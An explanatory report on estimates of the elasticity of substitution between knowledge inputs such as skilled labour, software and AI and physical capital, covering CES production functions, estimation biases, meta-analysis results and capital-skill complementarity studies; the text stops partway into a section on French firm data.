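# Can knowledge replace physical capital? Estimates of the elasticity of substitution

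## What does the elasticity of substitution measure, and why does it matter whether it is above one?

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it in the early 1930s, and economists have mostly applied it to labour and capital. It is just as relevant to whether expertise, software and artificial intelligence (AI) could make up for a shortage of machines and buildings.

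Suppose two machine shops make the same part. One has ten machine tools and an ordinary engineering staff. The other has five identical tools but more engineers, who spend longer planning each job to reduce the machine time spent on trial cuts and scrap. The two shops make the same number of parts only if the extra planning halves the machine time each part needs. Some planning surely saves machine time, but further planning eventually saves little, because there is hardly any scrap left to prevent and the metal still takes a certain time to cut.

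σ puts a number on how quickly that trouble sets in. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a one per cent change in their relative price, while output stays the same. Suppose machine tools become 2 per cent dearer relative to engineers. A shop that keeps its costs as low as it can will then use about 1 per cent fewer tools per engineer if σ is 0.5, and about 4 per cent fewer if σ is 2. The price is only a way of revealing something technical: a shop with easy alternatives to its tools drops them readily when they get expensive.

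This is essentially Robinson's 1933 definition. Hicks's 1932 definition instead starts from how much an extra unit of one input raises the value of an extra unit of the other. The stronger that effect, the lower σ. In their literature review *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, Knoblach and Stöckl (2019) note that the two definitions agree when there are only two inputs, doubling both doubles output, and markets are perfectly competitive. Economists have proposed many generalisations for three or more inputs, so a value of σ is hard to interpret without knowing which pair of inputs it compares.

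### From small changes to large ones

The definition covers a small change in price. A shop with half the tools, or an economy with ten times the expertise, needs a formula for output at very different mixes of inputs. Until 1961 most economists used the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is always one. It fitted the fairly steady division of income between workers and owners of capital in many developed economies, but it fitted individual industries less well. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow therefore developed a more flexible formula, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function, in "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency" (1961). Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, credits that paper with introducing the function to economics. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production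 Functions*, wrote more cautiously that it "first popularized" it. For a knowledge input C and physical capital K the function is

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Y is output. The weight a is the factor share of C, the part of income that goes to the knowledge input at the starting mix. Y, C and K are multiples of their starting levels, so Y = 1 when C = 1 and K = 1.

At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions. If each tool needs one engineer, a second engineer at the same tool adds nothing. When σ is between zero and one, each extra engineer adds to output, but by less than the one before, and economists call the two inputs gross complements. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, Y = C^a·K^(1−a), and a 1 per cent increase in C raises output by about (a × 1) per cent, however much C there is already. Above one the inputs are gross substitutes. As σ goes to infinity,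 output becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, and an engineer can replace the same amount of machinery whether the shop has a hundred tools or none.

The dividing line at one matters because, if C grows and K does not, output has a ceiling only when σ is below one. In that case ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks as C grows. At σ = 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1 and C^ρ is 1/C. As C grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and output approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, that ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.8.

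Output as a multiple of its starting level, with K fixed and a = 0.5:

| σ | C doubled | C × 10 | C × 100 | C unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10.0 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no ceiling |

When C only doubles, σ makes little difference. Output rises by a third at σ = 0.5 and by a little under a half at σ = 2. The ceiling on output when σ is below one can also be too far away to matter. At σ = 0.5, a ninefold increase in C brings output to 90 per cent of its limit, but at σ = 0.8 it takes about 780 times the original C to get even halfway. Output also changes little as σ crosses one. A tenfold rise in C multiplies output by about 3.1 at σ = 0.95 and by about 3.3 at σ = 1.05, although output has a ceiling in the first case (more than 500,000 times its original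 level) and none in the second. So for anyone interested in the next few years, the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 matters far more than whether σ is just above or just below one.

With the ten-tool machine shop as the reference point and a = 0.5, the five-tool shop needs twice as much knowledge input to match its output if σ is 1, and about 2.3 times as much if σ is 0.8. If σ is 0.5, no amount is enough, because the five-tool shop can approach the ten-tool shop's output but never reach it.

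That last result depends on a as well as on σ. The less a producer relied on machines to begin with, the higher the ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.4 when the knowledge input earns 30 per cent of income and 2.5 when it earns 60 per cent. At σ = 0.8, the same two shares give about 4 and 39. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so a producer that doubles its machines doubles the most it could produce with any quantity of knowledge.

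De La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, state the standard proposition that the faster-growing of two inputs gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one. In the tenfold case above, the share of the knowledge input rises from 50 per cent to 76 per cent at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5 it falls to 9 per cent, because abundant expertise loses value when machines are scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, apply this reasoning to an economy in which AI can do every essential task. They expect physical capital to become the bottleneck on growth and its share of income to rise towards 100 per cent. Their conclusion depends on σ being below one, which they assume rather than estimate.

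Knoblach and Stöckl point out that when σ is above one, inputs are gross substitutes and therefore inessential, meaning the formula gives positive output even when one input is absent. At σ = 2 and a = 0.5, engineers with no machines would still make a quarter of the original number of parts, which is implausible for machined metal. The CES function assumes the same σ at every mix of inputs, and a value that describes modest differences between real firms may be badly wrong at the extremes. Economists have other functions in which σ varies with the mix. Any calculation that multiplies C by a hundred depends heavily on the assumption that σ stays constant.

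The elasticity also depends on whether it is measured for a single producer or a whole economy. Hicks thought that an economy has more ways to substitute than a single producer does. Firms can switch between known methods, inventors can add new ones, and buyers can switch to other products. An economy short of factories could therefore shift towards consulting and software, and its σ would look high. But for a government that needs a particular quantity of ships or transformers, the σ of the shipyard or the transformer plant is the better guide.

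### What counts as knowledge

Physical capital, also called tangible capital, means equipment and structures, such as machine tools, power stations and warehouses. Knowledge inputs are skilled labour, intangible capital and AI cognition. Intangible capital consists of lasting assets without physical form, such as software, databases, research results and organisational know-how. AI cognition is the mental work that AI systems do.

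Computers and robots look like borderline cases. Growiec and colleagues class both as physical capital because machines perform physical actions and need a human or an AI to direct them. On that view, a robot is capital and the program that steers it is a knowledge input. The distinction is sensible but awkward, because AI cognition itself runs on chips in data centres, which count as physical capital. A hundredfold rise in C with K fixed therefore requires either much more efficient programs or computers that have already been built.

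Other models divide inputs differently. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) has a single input for "AI capital" that covers clusters of specialised chips, data-centre infrastructure and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. This input combines knowledge that a firm can copy in minutes with physical capital that needs land, power and a construction crew. The model also uses one elasticity for all three of its inputs, which are traditional capital, labour and AI capital, so by construction AI replaces a building exactly as easily as it replaces a worker. Such a model cannot show whether knowledge makes up for missing physical capital, whatever value the elasticity takes.

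The modeller can avoid this with a nest, a group of inputs that are combined into a composite before being combined with the rest. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts labour and AI in an inner nest, with a σ of 2 between them, and uses a separate, outer σ between physical capital and the labour–AI composite. In this model, more AI raises wages if the outer σ exceeds roughly two-thirds and lowers them if it is below that. The outer σ is also the one needed for the two machine shops, because evidence that AI can do an engineer's job concerns the inner σ and doesn't show whether AI can substitute for the lathe.

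How the physical input is defined can matter just as much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for AI research at 2.58 when the physical input is all research computing, but at about zero when it is experiments near the largest current scale.

### Why every estimate uses a stand-in

Past production data contain very little AI cognition, so economists who want to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and physical capital have to rely on estimates for other inputs. These inputs are poor matches for AI cognition, each for different reasons.

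Estimates most commonly measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole, which includes manual work. A warehouse can manage with fewer forklifts by hiring more porters, but an AI system without a robot body cannot do the porters' work. A σ between capital and all labour may therefore overstate how easily AI could replace capital. It could also understate it, since much of that labour involves little of the planning and diagnosis at which AI might excel.

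Skilled labour comes closer, but skilled workers also do physical work. A maintenance engineer, for example, both diagnoses a faulty pump and repairs it. Skilled workers also take years to train, and a firm cannot copy its best one. Growiec and colleagues observe that AI, by contrast, can spread almost instantly across available hardware. A σ estimated from small differences in the number of graduates is therefore weak evidence for claims about such abundance.

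Like AI, software has no physical form and is easy to copy. But most software in historical data follows fixed instructions rather than generating solutions to unfamiliar production problems. Firms also tend to buy software together with the machines it runs on, so the two can look like complements more because of how firms buy them than because of the technology.

Research affects production less directly. It produces new designs or methods, usually after a delay, and these often change what machines can do. Research is the best stand-in for AI if AI speeds up invention, but skilled labour is better if AI mostly schedules jobs and answers maintenance questions in existing plants. Neither is the same as AI cognition, and an average of the estimates for all four stand-ins would not correspond to any real input.

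### Replacing machines and improving them

σ does not measure every way to get more from five machine tools. If a programmer writes control software that lets each tool cut twice as fast, the shop has, in effect, ten tools. This is factor-augmenting technical change, which makes each unit of an input do the work of more than one. In the CES function, it multiplies physical capital K by a factor B, so B·K replaces K. The ceiling rises in proportion to B.

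With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, ten times the knowledge input raises output from 1 to 1.82, and going from ten times to infinity adds only another 0.18. If the knowledge input stays at ten times and each machine does the work of two, output reaches 3.33. When σ is low, then, expertise adds the most by improving the machines, and a low σ does not by itself rule out large gains from AI.

Models often leave out augmentation of physical capital. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* has multipliers for labour and for AI capital but none for traditional capital, which benefits only from a general term that raises the productivity of all inputs together. Better AI in that model cannot specifically make an existing factory's machines more productive. In real plants, substitution and augmentation are hard to tell apart, which is one of the main difficulties of estimating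 σ. Planning that engineers must repeat for every batch is substitution, and a program that somebody writes once is closer to augmentation, but both appear in the accounts as more parts per tool.

Technical change can also alter σ itself. Feder (2025) separates progress that augments labour or capital from changes in the curvature of the production function, which make the inputs easier or harder to swap. If a shop replaces single-purpose tools with general ones that software can set up for almost any part, its engineers have far more ways to work around a missing machine, and an estimate of σ from before the change would no longer describe the shop.

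## How do economists estimate it, and what can bias the answer?

Economists have estimated σ most often between physical capital and all labour, which makes that pair the best benchmark for judging methods. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) gathered 3,186 published estimates from 121 studies. In an earlier version of the paper (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), about three-quarters of the estimates lie between zero and one, 21 per cent are above one, and 4 per cent are negative, which makes little economic sense. Researchers can find a published estimate to support almost any value between 0 and 1.5. Much of this variation comes from how economists estimate σ.

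### Three methods

The simplest method compares input ratios with relative prices. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of using a machine, and firms respond by raising the number of machines per worker by 4 per cent. Then σ is about 4/10, or 0.4. With figures for many years, industries or countries, a regression finds the line that best fits

log(K/L) = constant + σ·log(w/r).

Here L is labour, w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital, the cost of using a machine for a year. The slope of the line is σ, but only if firms keep their costs as low as they can and cannot influence the prices they pay. Such a firm adds machines until the last pound spent on them yields as much output as the last pound spent on wages, so economists can infer from its choices how well machines and labour replace each other.

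Many studies use only half of this information, comparing either output per worker with wages or output per unit of capital with the rental price. In theory both comparisons give the same σ, but Gechert and colleagues find that estimates average 1.1 using wages and 0.5 using the rental price. One likely reason is that wages reflect skill. If one country's workers are twice as efficient as another's, they may earn and produce twice as much, even if machines and labour work only in fixed proportions. A regression on those two countries would then give a σ of one when the true value is zero.

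Causation also runs both ways, because a country that builds many machines pushes down their rental price. Economists therefore look for price changes that firms did not cause. A common tool is the shift-share instrument, which predicts a price change for one firm or place from economy-wide changes and its initial exposure to them.

The second method fits the production function directly to figures for output, capital and labour. An approximation that Jan Kmenta published in 1967 shows why this is hard. With K and L as multiples of their starting levels and π as capital's share of income,

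log Y ≈ constant + π·log K + (1−π)·log L + [(σ−1)/(2σ)]·π(1−π)·(log K − log L)².

Without the last term this is the Cobb-Douglas function, so only that term depends on σ. Suppose π is 0.5 and capital per worker is 20 per cent above its starting level. Output is then only about 0.4 per cent lower if σ is 0.5 than if σ is 1. A mild recession or a revision to the statistics can easily hide a difference that small. Kmenta's formula is also most accurate near σ = 1, and estimates that rely on it tend to be close to 1.

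Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, combine the two approaches. They estimate three equations together: the production function, an equation for labour's share of income and an equation for capital's share. The same σ appears in all three, so it has to fit the income shares as well as output. They also normalise the production function, which means measuring each variable relative to a baseline such as its average over the period:

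Y/Y₀ = [π₀·(B_K·K/K₀)^ρ + (1−π₀)·(B_L·L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The zeros mark baseline values. B_K and B_L are the factors by which technical change has multiplied the efficiency of capital and labour since the baseline, so both start at one. Without normalisation, the weight on capital depends on the units of measurement and on σ, so an economist who changes σ from 0.5 to 0.8 may unintentionally change the weight too. In the normalised function, the weight is capital's share of income at the baseline, which the economist can observe or estimate separately.

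### Why the same data fit many values of σ

Klump and colleagues designed their system to get around a problem that more data alone can't solve. In the example above, wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, machines per worker rose by 4 per cent, and σ came out at 0.4. That answer assumes that technical change did not favour either input. Otherwise, for small changes,

growth of K/L = σ·(growth of w/r) + (1−σ)·(growth of B_L/B_K).

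Nobody observes the last term directly, and each guess about it gives a different σ:

| Assumed growth of labour's efficiency relative to capital's | σ that fits the same data |
|---|---|
| +2% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.4 |
| −5% | 0.6 |
| +16% | 2 |

A second year of data adds another equation, but also another unknown rate of bias. The history of a single economy is compatible with any value of σ unless the economist assumes something about the form of technical change. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved this general result in 1978, and Stewart and Li explain it in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*

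Economists usually assume that the efficiency of each input grows at a steady rate, and estimate σ from years in which prices and input ratios depart from their trends. Assuming no bias is much riskier. Suppose capital per worker doubles over several decades, wages double relative to the rental price of capital, and income shares stay the same. With no bias, σ must be one. But a σ of 0.5 fits just as well if labour's efficiency doubled relative to capital's, because half of the rise in capital per worker then comes from prices and half from technology. Pol Antràs argued in 2004 that Ernst Berndt's influential 1976 study had found a σ of about one for the United States because it assumed no bias.

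*Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) tested the methods by simulation. The economists chose the true σ and the true rates of technical change, generated many artificial economies with random disturbances, and checked how close each method came to the true σ. Estimating the equations jointly did better than estimating any one alone, especially with normalisation. Without normalisation, the estimates tended towards one. *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2012) found that a wrong assumption about technical change can substantially bias the estimate of σ. When income shares are stable, the bias is again towards one, whether the true σ is above or below one.

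Simulation shows that a method works on economies that obey its assumptions. On actual US data for 1953 to 1998, Klump and colleagues estimated σ at between 0.5 and 0.7. They also found that labour's efficiency grew at a nearly constant rate, while growth in capital's efficiency faded. Stewart (2018), in *Normalized CES supply systems*, repeated the published version of their analysis with different software and got substantially the same results. He also warned that the statistical fit often has a spurious peak near σ = 1. When Stewart and Li applied the system to Canada for 1961 to 2012, they found several peaks and could not estimate σ reliably. Canada's official accounts treat capital and labour more consistently than the US series that Klump and colleagues assembled themselves, so poor data probably don't explain the failure. Estimates from a single country's history are therefore less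 certain than their standard errors suggest.

### The evidence from 121 studies

The average estimate of σ between capital and labour is 0.9 when each study has the same weight. Gechert and colleagues attribute most of the gap between this average and their preferred value to three biases.

Publication bias is the largest source of bias. An economist who gets a negative σ will suspect a mistake and try another specification, but one who gets a σ of 2 through an equally bad mistake may well publish it. Imprecise studies produce more extreme values in both directions, so if only the high ones are published, imprecise studies will report a higher σ on average. The published estimates show this pattern. By one method of correction, positive estimates are six times as likely to be published as negative ones. Estimates also cluster just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. In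 a narrow band around it, 30 estimates lie above and 9 below.

Correcting for publication bias lowers the mean elasticity to about 0.5. Most of the corrections that Gechert and colleagues try give a mean between 0.43 and 0.55. Two others, which allow for a study's method affecting both its precision and its result, give about 0.3 and 0.4.

The second bias comes from comparing countries, which differ in skills, prices and institutions as well as in capital. Studies that compare industries report elasticities about 0.2 lower. The third bias comes from ignoring how firms' use of capital responds to its rental price and relying on the wage equation instead, which adds nearly 0.3. Removing all three biases leaves a mean of 0.3. Gechert and colleagues also get 0.3 when they apply a longer list of choices they regard as best practice, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.60.

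The value of 0.5 seems better supported than 0.3 because it depends on fewer judgements about what counts as good method. If country-level data are acceptable, the best-practice figure also rises back to 0.5. Correcting the mean of 0.9 down to either value matters a great deal when capital is scarce. With capital fixed and equal income shares, unlimited labour could multiply output by at most 1.3 if σ is 0.3, 2 if it is 0.5 and 2.8 if it is 0.6, compared with 512 at the uncorrected mean.

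Across the 121 studies, assumptions about technical change make little systematic difference to estimates of σ, which fits poorly with Antràs's argument. This is mildly reassuring, but the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified remains, because researchers who allow for biased technical change still have to assume how the bias evolves.

Gechert and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2018. They found that newer data give higher estimates, by 0.004 for each later year. At that rate, an estimate of 0.3 would take about 175 years to reach one. Feder has since proposed a method based on a dynamic CES function, in which σ can change over time.

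### The dispute over an elasticity above one

The most influential recent estimate of σ above one comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's "The Global Decline of the Labor Share" (2014). They wanted to explain why workers' share of income had fallen in many countries while investment goods became cheaper. Cheaper capital raises capital's share only if σ is above one. They estimated a σ of about 1.25 from differences between countries in the price of capital.

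Andrew Glover and Jacob Short replied in "Can capital deepening explain the global decline in labor's share?" (2020). According to Gechert and colleagues, Glover and Short attribute the high estimate to biases and argue that capital accumulation cannot explain the decline in labor's share. There are good reasons to be wary of the original estimate. It relies on comparisons between countries, which tend to give higher values than comparisons between industries. The cost of using a new machine also depends on interest rates and depreciation, not only on its price.

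Labour's share can also fall when σ is below one, for instance because of automation or offshoring. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, cite evidence that most of the US decline came from sales moving to large firms that already paid little of their income to workers. Labour's share inside the typical firm did not fall in the same way. So σ could be well below one in each firm even if it appears to be above one in economy-wide data.

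### From plants to the whole economy

The economists Oberfield and Raval build the economy-wide σ from data on individual plants. When machines become dearer, each plant uses fewer of them per worker. Plants that depend heavily on machines also have to raise their prices by more, so they lose customers to plants that depend on them less. In the simplest case, where all plants have the same σ and face the same demand conditions, the two effects combine as

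σ(economy) = (1−χ)·σ(plant) + χ·ε.

ε is the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when it raises its price by 1 per cent relative to its rivals. χ (chi) measures how much plants differ. It is the variance of capital's share of costs across plants, divided by α(1−α), where α is the average share. If all plants use the same mix of inputs, χ is zero and nothing is gained by moving production between them.

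If two plants of equal size each have a σ of 0.4 and an ε of 4, and capital accounts for 30 per cent of costs in one and 50 per cent in the other, χ is about 0.04 and the economy-wide σ is 0.55. If the shares are 20 and 60 per cent, χ is about 0.17 and the economy-wide σ is 1. The economy-wide σ is higher in the second case, although neither plant is better at replacing machines, because the economy shifts further away from goods that need the most machines when machines become more expensive.

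Oberfield and Raval estimate σ within plants and how buyers respond to prices, and they measure the differences between plants directly. Their plant-level values are close to a half, and economists usually group their result for US manufacturing as a whole with estimates of about 0.6 to 0.7. Because they compare plants at a single point in time, they don't need to assume how technology changed over the decades. Their method does depend on a good model of demand and on wage differences that don't just reflect better workers. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) extends the approach to economies in which producers buy materials and parts from one another.

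### More than two inputs

When capital and labour are the only inputs, economists have just one ratio to track. When software is a third input, the answer depends on which quantities they compare after a price changes. Suppose machines become 1 per cent more expensive and, to produce the same output, a firm uses 0.4 per cent fewer machines and 0.1 per cent less software, and hires more engineers instead.

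The Allen elasticity is the change in software divided by machines' share of costs. If that share is 25 per cent, the elasticity is −0.1/0.25, or −0.4. The negative sign means that software and machines are complements, since the firm uses less of both. The Morishima elasticity is based on the ratio of software to machines, which rises by 0.3 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.3 and the two count as weak substitutes. Both numbers describe the same firm correctly. The 121 studies include some Allen elasticities, but Gechert and colleagues find that leaving out such partial elasticities does not change their conclusions.

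The estimate also depends on how the economist groups inputs into nests. Lashkari and colleagues put software and computer hardware in one nest, and other capital and labour in another. Their σ therefore measures how easily information technology replaces machine tools and workers as a bundle, not which of the two it replaces more easily. Moving an input to another nest can even change the finding from substitutes to complements. The economist also has to combine the inputs in each nest into one quantity, usually with a separate elasticity for that nest, and any error in this step carries over into the estimate between nests.

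### Measuring intangible capital

Firms usually own their capital, so there is often no rent for an economist to observe. The standard solution is to impute one:

rental price = purchase price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − expected rise in the asset's price).

For a lathe, the markets for new and used machines supply most of the numbers needed to calculate its annual cost. Software that a firm wrote for itself has no purchase price, and economists must partly guess how fast it depreciates. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a stable asset price, software worth £100 costs £20 a year if it loses 15 per cent of its value annually, and £38 if it loses 33 per cent.

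An error of constant size does little harm, because in a regression on logarithms it changes only the intercept. Errors that vary are worse, and can bias the estimate of σ in either direction. If half the variation in the measured price ratio is random error in the depreciation rate, and the quantities are right, a true σ of 0.4 will look like 0.2. But statisticians often calculate the quantity of software by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that is too high makes the quantity too low. If half the variation in the measured price ratio comes from such index errors, a true σ of 0.4 will look like 0.7.

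Even physical capital can be measured in more than one way. In Stewart and Li's Canadian data, the quality-adjusted measure of capital rises relative to output over the half-century, and its implied price falls. The unadjusted measure and its price are much steadier. Both measures cover the same machines and buildings, but the trends in the regression depend on which one economists use.

Some intangible assets are missing from the accounts. When a firm spends on training or reorganising its work, the accounts usually record a cost and no asset. If output later rises, the gain looks like technical change, and the spending that produced it never enters the estimate of σ. Missing assets also make it hard to attribute income to its sources. In the Canadian accounts, labour receives 60.9 per cent of business income on average and the imputed cost of capital is 36.8 per cent. The remaining 2.3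 per cent could be the return on unrecorded intangibles, a result of economies of scale, or a markup, the margin that firms with market power charge above their costs.

A small remainder of this kind can have a large effect on the estimate of σ if it grows. Suppose the cost of using equipment falls by 20 per cent relative to wages, and the share of income not going to workers rises from 35 to 40 per cent. An economist who counts all of that share as equipment's income will conclude that σ is about 2. But if 10 of those 40 points are new markups or the return on unrecorded know-how, equipment's share has fallen to 30 per cent, and σ is about 0.7. Klump and colleagues include a markup in their system, but they treat it as constant, so it cannot account for a growing gap.

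## Can skilled workers replace machines?

Most of the estimates so far treat workers as a single input, without distinguishing a porter from a production engineer. In 1969 Zvi Griliches proposed that equipment replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, a hypothesis called capital-skill complementarity. He looked for evidence in regions with different mixes of skilled and unskilled workers.

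Whether skilled workers can replace machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between equipment and skilled labour. Griliches's hypothesis is about the gap between this σ and the one for unskilled labour. A gap of one is consistent with a σ of 0.7 for skilled workers and 1.7 for unskilled workers, in which case no number of graduates could make up for a severe shortage of machines. It is equally consistent with 1.5 and 2.5, in which case enough graduates could. Economists have mostly focused on the gap, so their results need some reworking before they can be used to estimate σ for skilled labour.

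### A model with four inputs

The most widely used estimates come from Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*. They wanted to explain why the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages, had risen in the United States since 1980. The number of graduates had grown much faster than the number of other workers, which should have lowered it. Most economists attributed the rise to technical change that nobody could observe directly.

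The model has four inputs: structures (K_s), equipment (K_e), skilled labour (S) and unskilled labour (U). Equipment and skilled labour form an inner nest, X. The outer nest combines X with unskilled labour, and structures enter last:

X = [λ·K_e^ρ₂ + (1−λ)·S^ρ₂]^(1/ρ₂)

Y = A·K_s^α·[μ·U^ρ₁ + (1−μ)·X^ρ₁]^((1−α)/ρ₁)

A is the general level of technology, and α, λ and μ are weights. As in the two-input CES function, each exponent determines an elasticity. ρ₂ determines σ_S, the elasticity between equipment and skilled labour, and ρ₁ determines σ_U, the elasticity between unskilled labour and the inner nest. Using US data for 1963 to 1992, Krusell and colleagues estimated σ_S at 0.67 and σ_U at 1.67.

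Economists usually describe 1.67 as the elasticity between equipment and unskilled labour. Because of how the model is nested, it is also the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers. Krusell and colleagues considered an alternative nesting in which equipment replaces both kinds of worker equally well, but rejected it because it did not fit the data.

The model assumes, rather than estimates, how well other inputs can replace structures such as buildings. Structures enter in Cobb-Douglas form, which sets their elasticity of substitution with all other inputs at one. Their weight α is about 0.12, so each halving of the stock of structures would cut output by only about 8 per cent. This assumption may be harmless in a study of wages, but it makes the model a poor guide to a country short of factory buildings and power stations.

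### What wages can reveal about machines

Graduates' pay enters the estimation because it depends on what an extra hour of a graduate's work adds to output. If machines make graduates more productive and do less for other workers, then a growing stock of machines should widen the pay gap. Leaving aside changes in the workers' own efficiency, the model implies that

growth of skill premium ≈ m·(1/σ_S − 1/σ_U)·(growth of K_e/S) − (1/σ_U)·(growth of S/U).

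Here m is equipment's share of the combined income of equipment and skilled labour. The first term is the upward effect of more equipment per graduate, and the second is the downward effect of more graduates. With the estimates of 0.67 and 1.67, the bracket is about 0.9 and 1/σ_U is about 0.6.

Suppose the number of graduates grows 3 per cent a year faster than the number of other workers, equipment per graduate grows by 5 per cent a year, and m is 0.4. The drag and the pull are then both about 1.8 per cent a year, so the skill premium stays flat.

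However, a flat premium does not prove that these elasticities are right. In this example, any pair in which σ_S is 0.4 times σ_U fits equally well, such as σ_S = 1 and σ_U = 2.5. A model with no capital-skill complementarity, in which both elasticities are 1.67, also fits if graduates' efficiency grows about 4.5 per cent a year faster than other workers'. This is the same problem of biased technical change, but between two kinds of worker.

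Krusell and colleagues narrow the possibilities in two ways. First, they assume that each group's efficiency can fluctuate from year to year, but that neither group gets steadily more efficient relative to the other. Second, they fit three equations together. One is for labour's share of income, another is for the ratio of graduates' total pay to that of everyone else, and the third requires investors to expect the same return on equipment as on structures.

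Krusell and colleagues estimate their model in two stages. They first predict hours worked from the capital stocks, the past price of equipment, a time trend and a business-cycle indicator, because hours may respond to shocks in efficiency. They then simulate the model with random shocks to efficiency and search for the parameters that bring its predictions closest to the data. They also adjust equipment for quality, since a computer in 1992 did far more than one that cost the same in 1963.

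Krusell and colleagues found that changes in measured input quantities could account for most of the variation in the skill premium over about 30 years, a considerable success for a model with no hidden trend in technology. But this is only indirect evidence that skilled workers can replace machines, because the data don't include plants run with half the usual equipment and twice the usual engineers.

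The estimate of σ_S is also more precise than that of σ_U. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.71 for σ_S, but just under 1 to about 7 for σ_U. *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021) applied the same method to the same data and found almost identical elasticities. Yet its standard error for the parameter behind σ_U was about fifteen times smaller, so it is hard to know how far to trust either interval.

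### Twenty-seven more years of data

The original data end before most offices had the internet. Ohanian and colleagues extended them to 2019, when the quality-adjusted stock of equipment was more than eighty times its 1963 level. They first kept the old elasticities and applied them to the new data. The model tracked the skill premium well until the mid-2010s, but it predicted that labour's share of income would rise to about 78 per cent, when the actual share was falling.

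The wrong prediction arises because σ_S is below one. Graduates' numbers grew more slowly than the stock of equipment, so their share of income rises in the model. Re-estimating the model on the full period moderated this effect by raising σ_S to 0.76, and put σ_U at 1.76. When income is measured after depreciation, labour's share is more stable and σ_S is 0.72.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between skilled workers and equipment, σ_S, rose from 0.67 to 0.76 largely because labour's share of income fell. Ohanian and colleagues suggest that equipment may have started to replace skilled workers, for example through machine learning. But if labour's share fell because of offshoring or the shift of sales to large firms, part of the increase in σ_S doesn't reflect how well skilled workers and machines replace each other.

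Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2022), in *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, independently extended the data to 2017 and estimated σ_S at 0.76 and σ_U at 1.71. They conclude that capital-skill complementarity is becoming more important, but their estimates suggest the opposite, since the bracket in the formula for the skill premium falls from about 0.9 to 0.74. Ohanian and colleagues interpret nearly the same values as a modest weakening, which seems right. Both teams used the same model on much the same American data, so their similar results suggest that the arithmetic is correct but add little evidence for the assumptions.

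These studies also use a broader definition of equipment than the everyday one. Ohanian and colleagues include intellectual property products, a category in the US accounts that includes software and research. Their σ_S therefore measures how well graduates replace a mixture of lathes, lorries, computers and software.

### Information technology alone

In the published version of the same paper, Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2023) also estimated the elasticities using only information and communications technology (ICT) capital instead of all equipment. The elasticities with all equipment were close to the original ones, but they found much more capital-skill complementarity with ICT capital.

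Stronger complementarity between ICT and skill doesn't necessarily make it harder to replace computers with graduates, because it only means a wider gap between ICT's σ with unskilled labour and its σ with skilled labour. Taniguchi and Yamada (2019), in *ICT Capital–Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality*, estimated both elasticities for the goods and service sectors of 14 rich countries between 1970 and 2005. The σ between ICT and skilled labour was 0.86, which is higher than the American estimates for all equipment. The gap is still wide because the σ between ICT and unskilled labour is much larger, at 2.3 when the price of ICT changes and 8.9 when the unskilled wage changes. These two figures differ because Taniguchi and Yamada use the Morishima elasticity, which can depend on which price changes when there are three or more inputs.

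Their method addresses one of the main weaknesses of the American studies. It lets the efficiency of each input follow its own trend in each country and sector, so it does not automatically attribute every rise in demand for graduates to ICT. To separate supply from demand, they predict changes in the inputs of one sector from worldwide growth in the industries of the other. When they estimate the two sectors separately, the σ between ICT and skilled labour is about 0.9 in both, and it barely changes when they control for collective wage bargaining.

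In *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2022), which uses the same international database, Taniguchi and Yamada define ICT capital as computers, communications equipment and software. An elasticity of 0.86 therefore measures substitution between graduates and a bundle that is partly a knowledge input. It is weak evidence on whether graduates can replace hardware such as server racks, and no evidence on whether they can replace non-ICT machinery such as blast furnaces.

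### Evidence from French firms

In *Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy*, Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues (2024) argue that national time series cannot separate the effect of cheaper equipment from the effect of other technical change favouring skilled workers. They therefore start with individual firms in France, using tax returns, payroll records and customs data.

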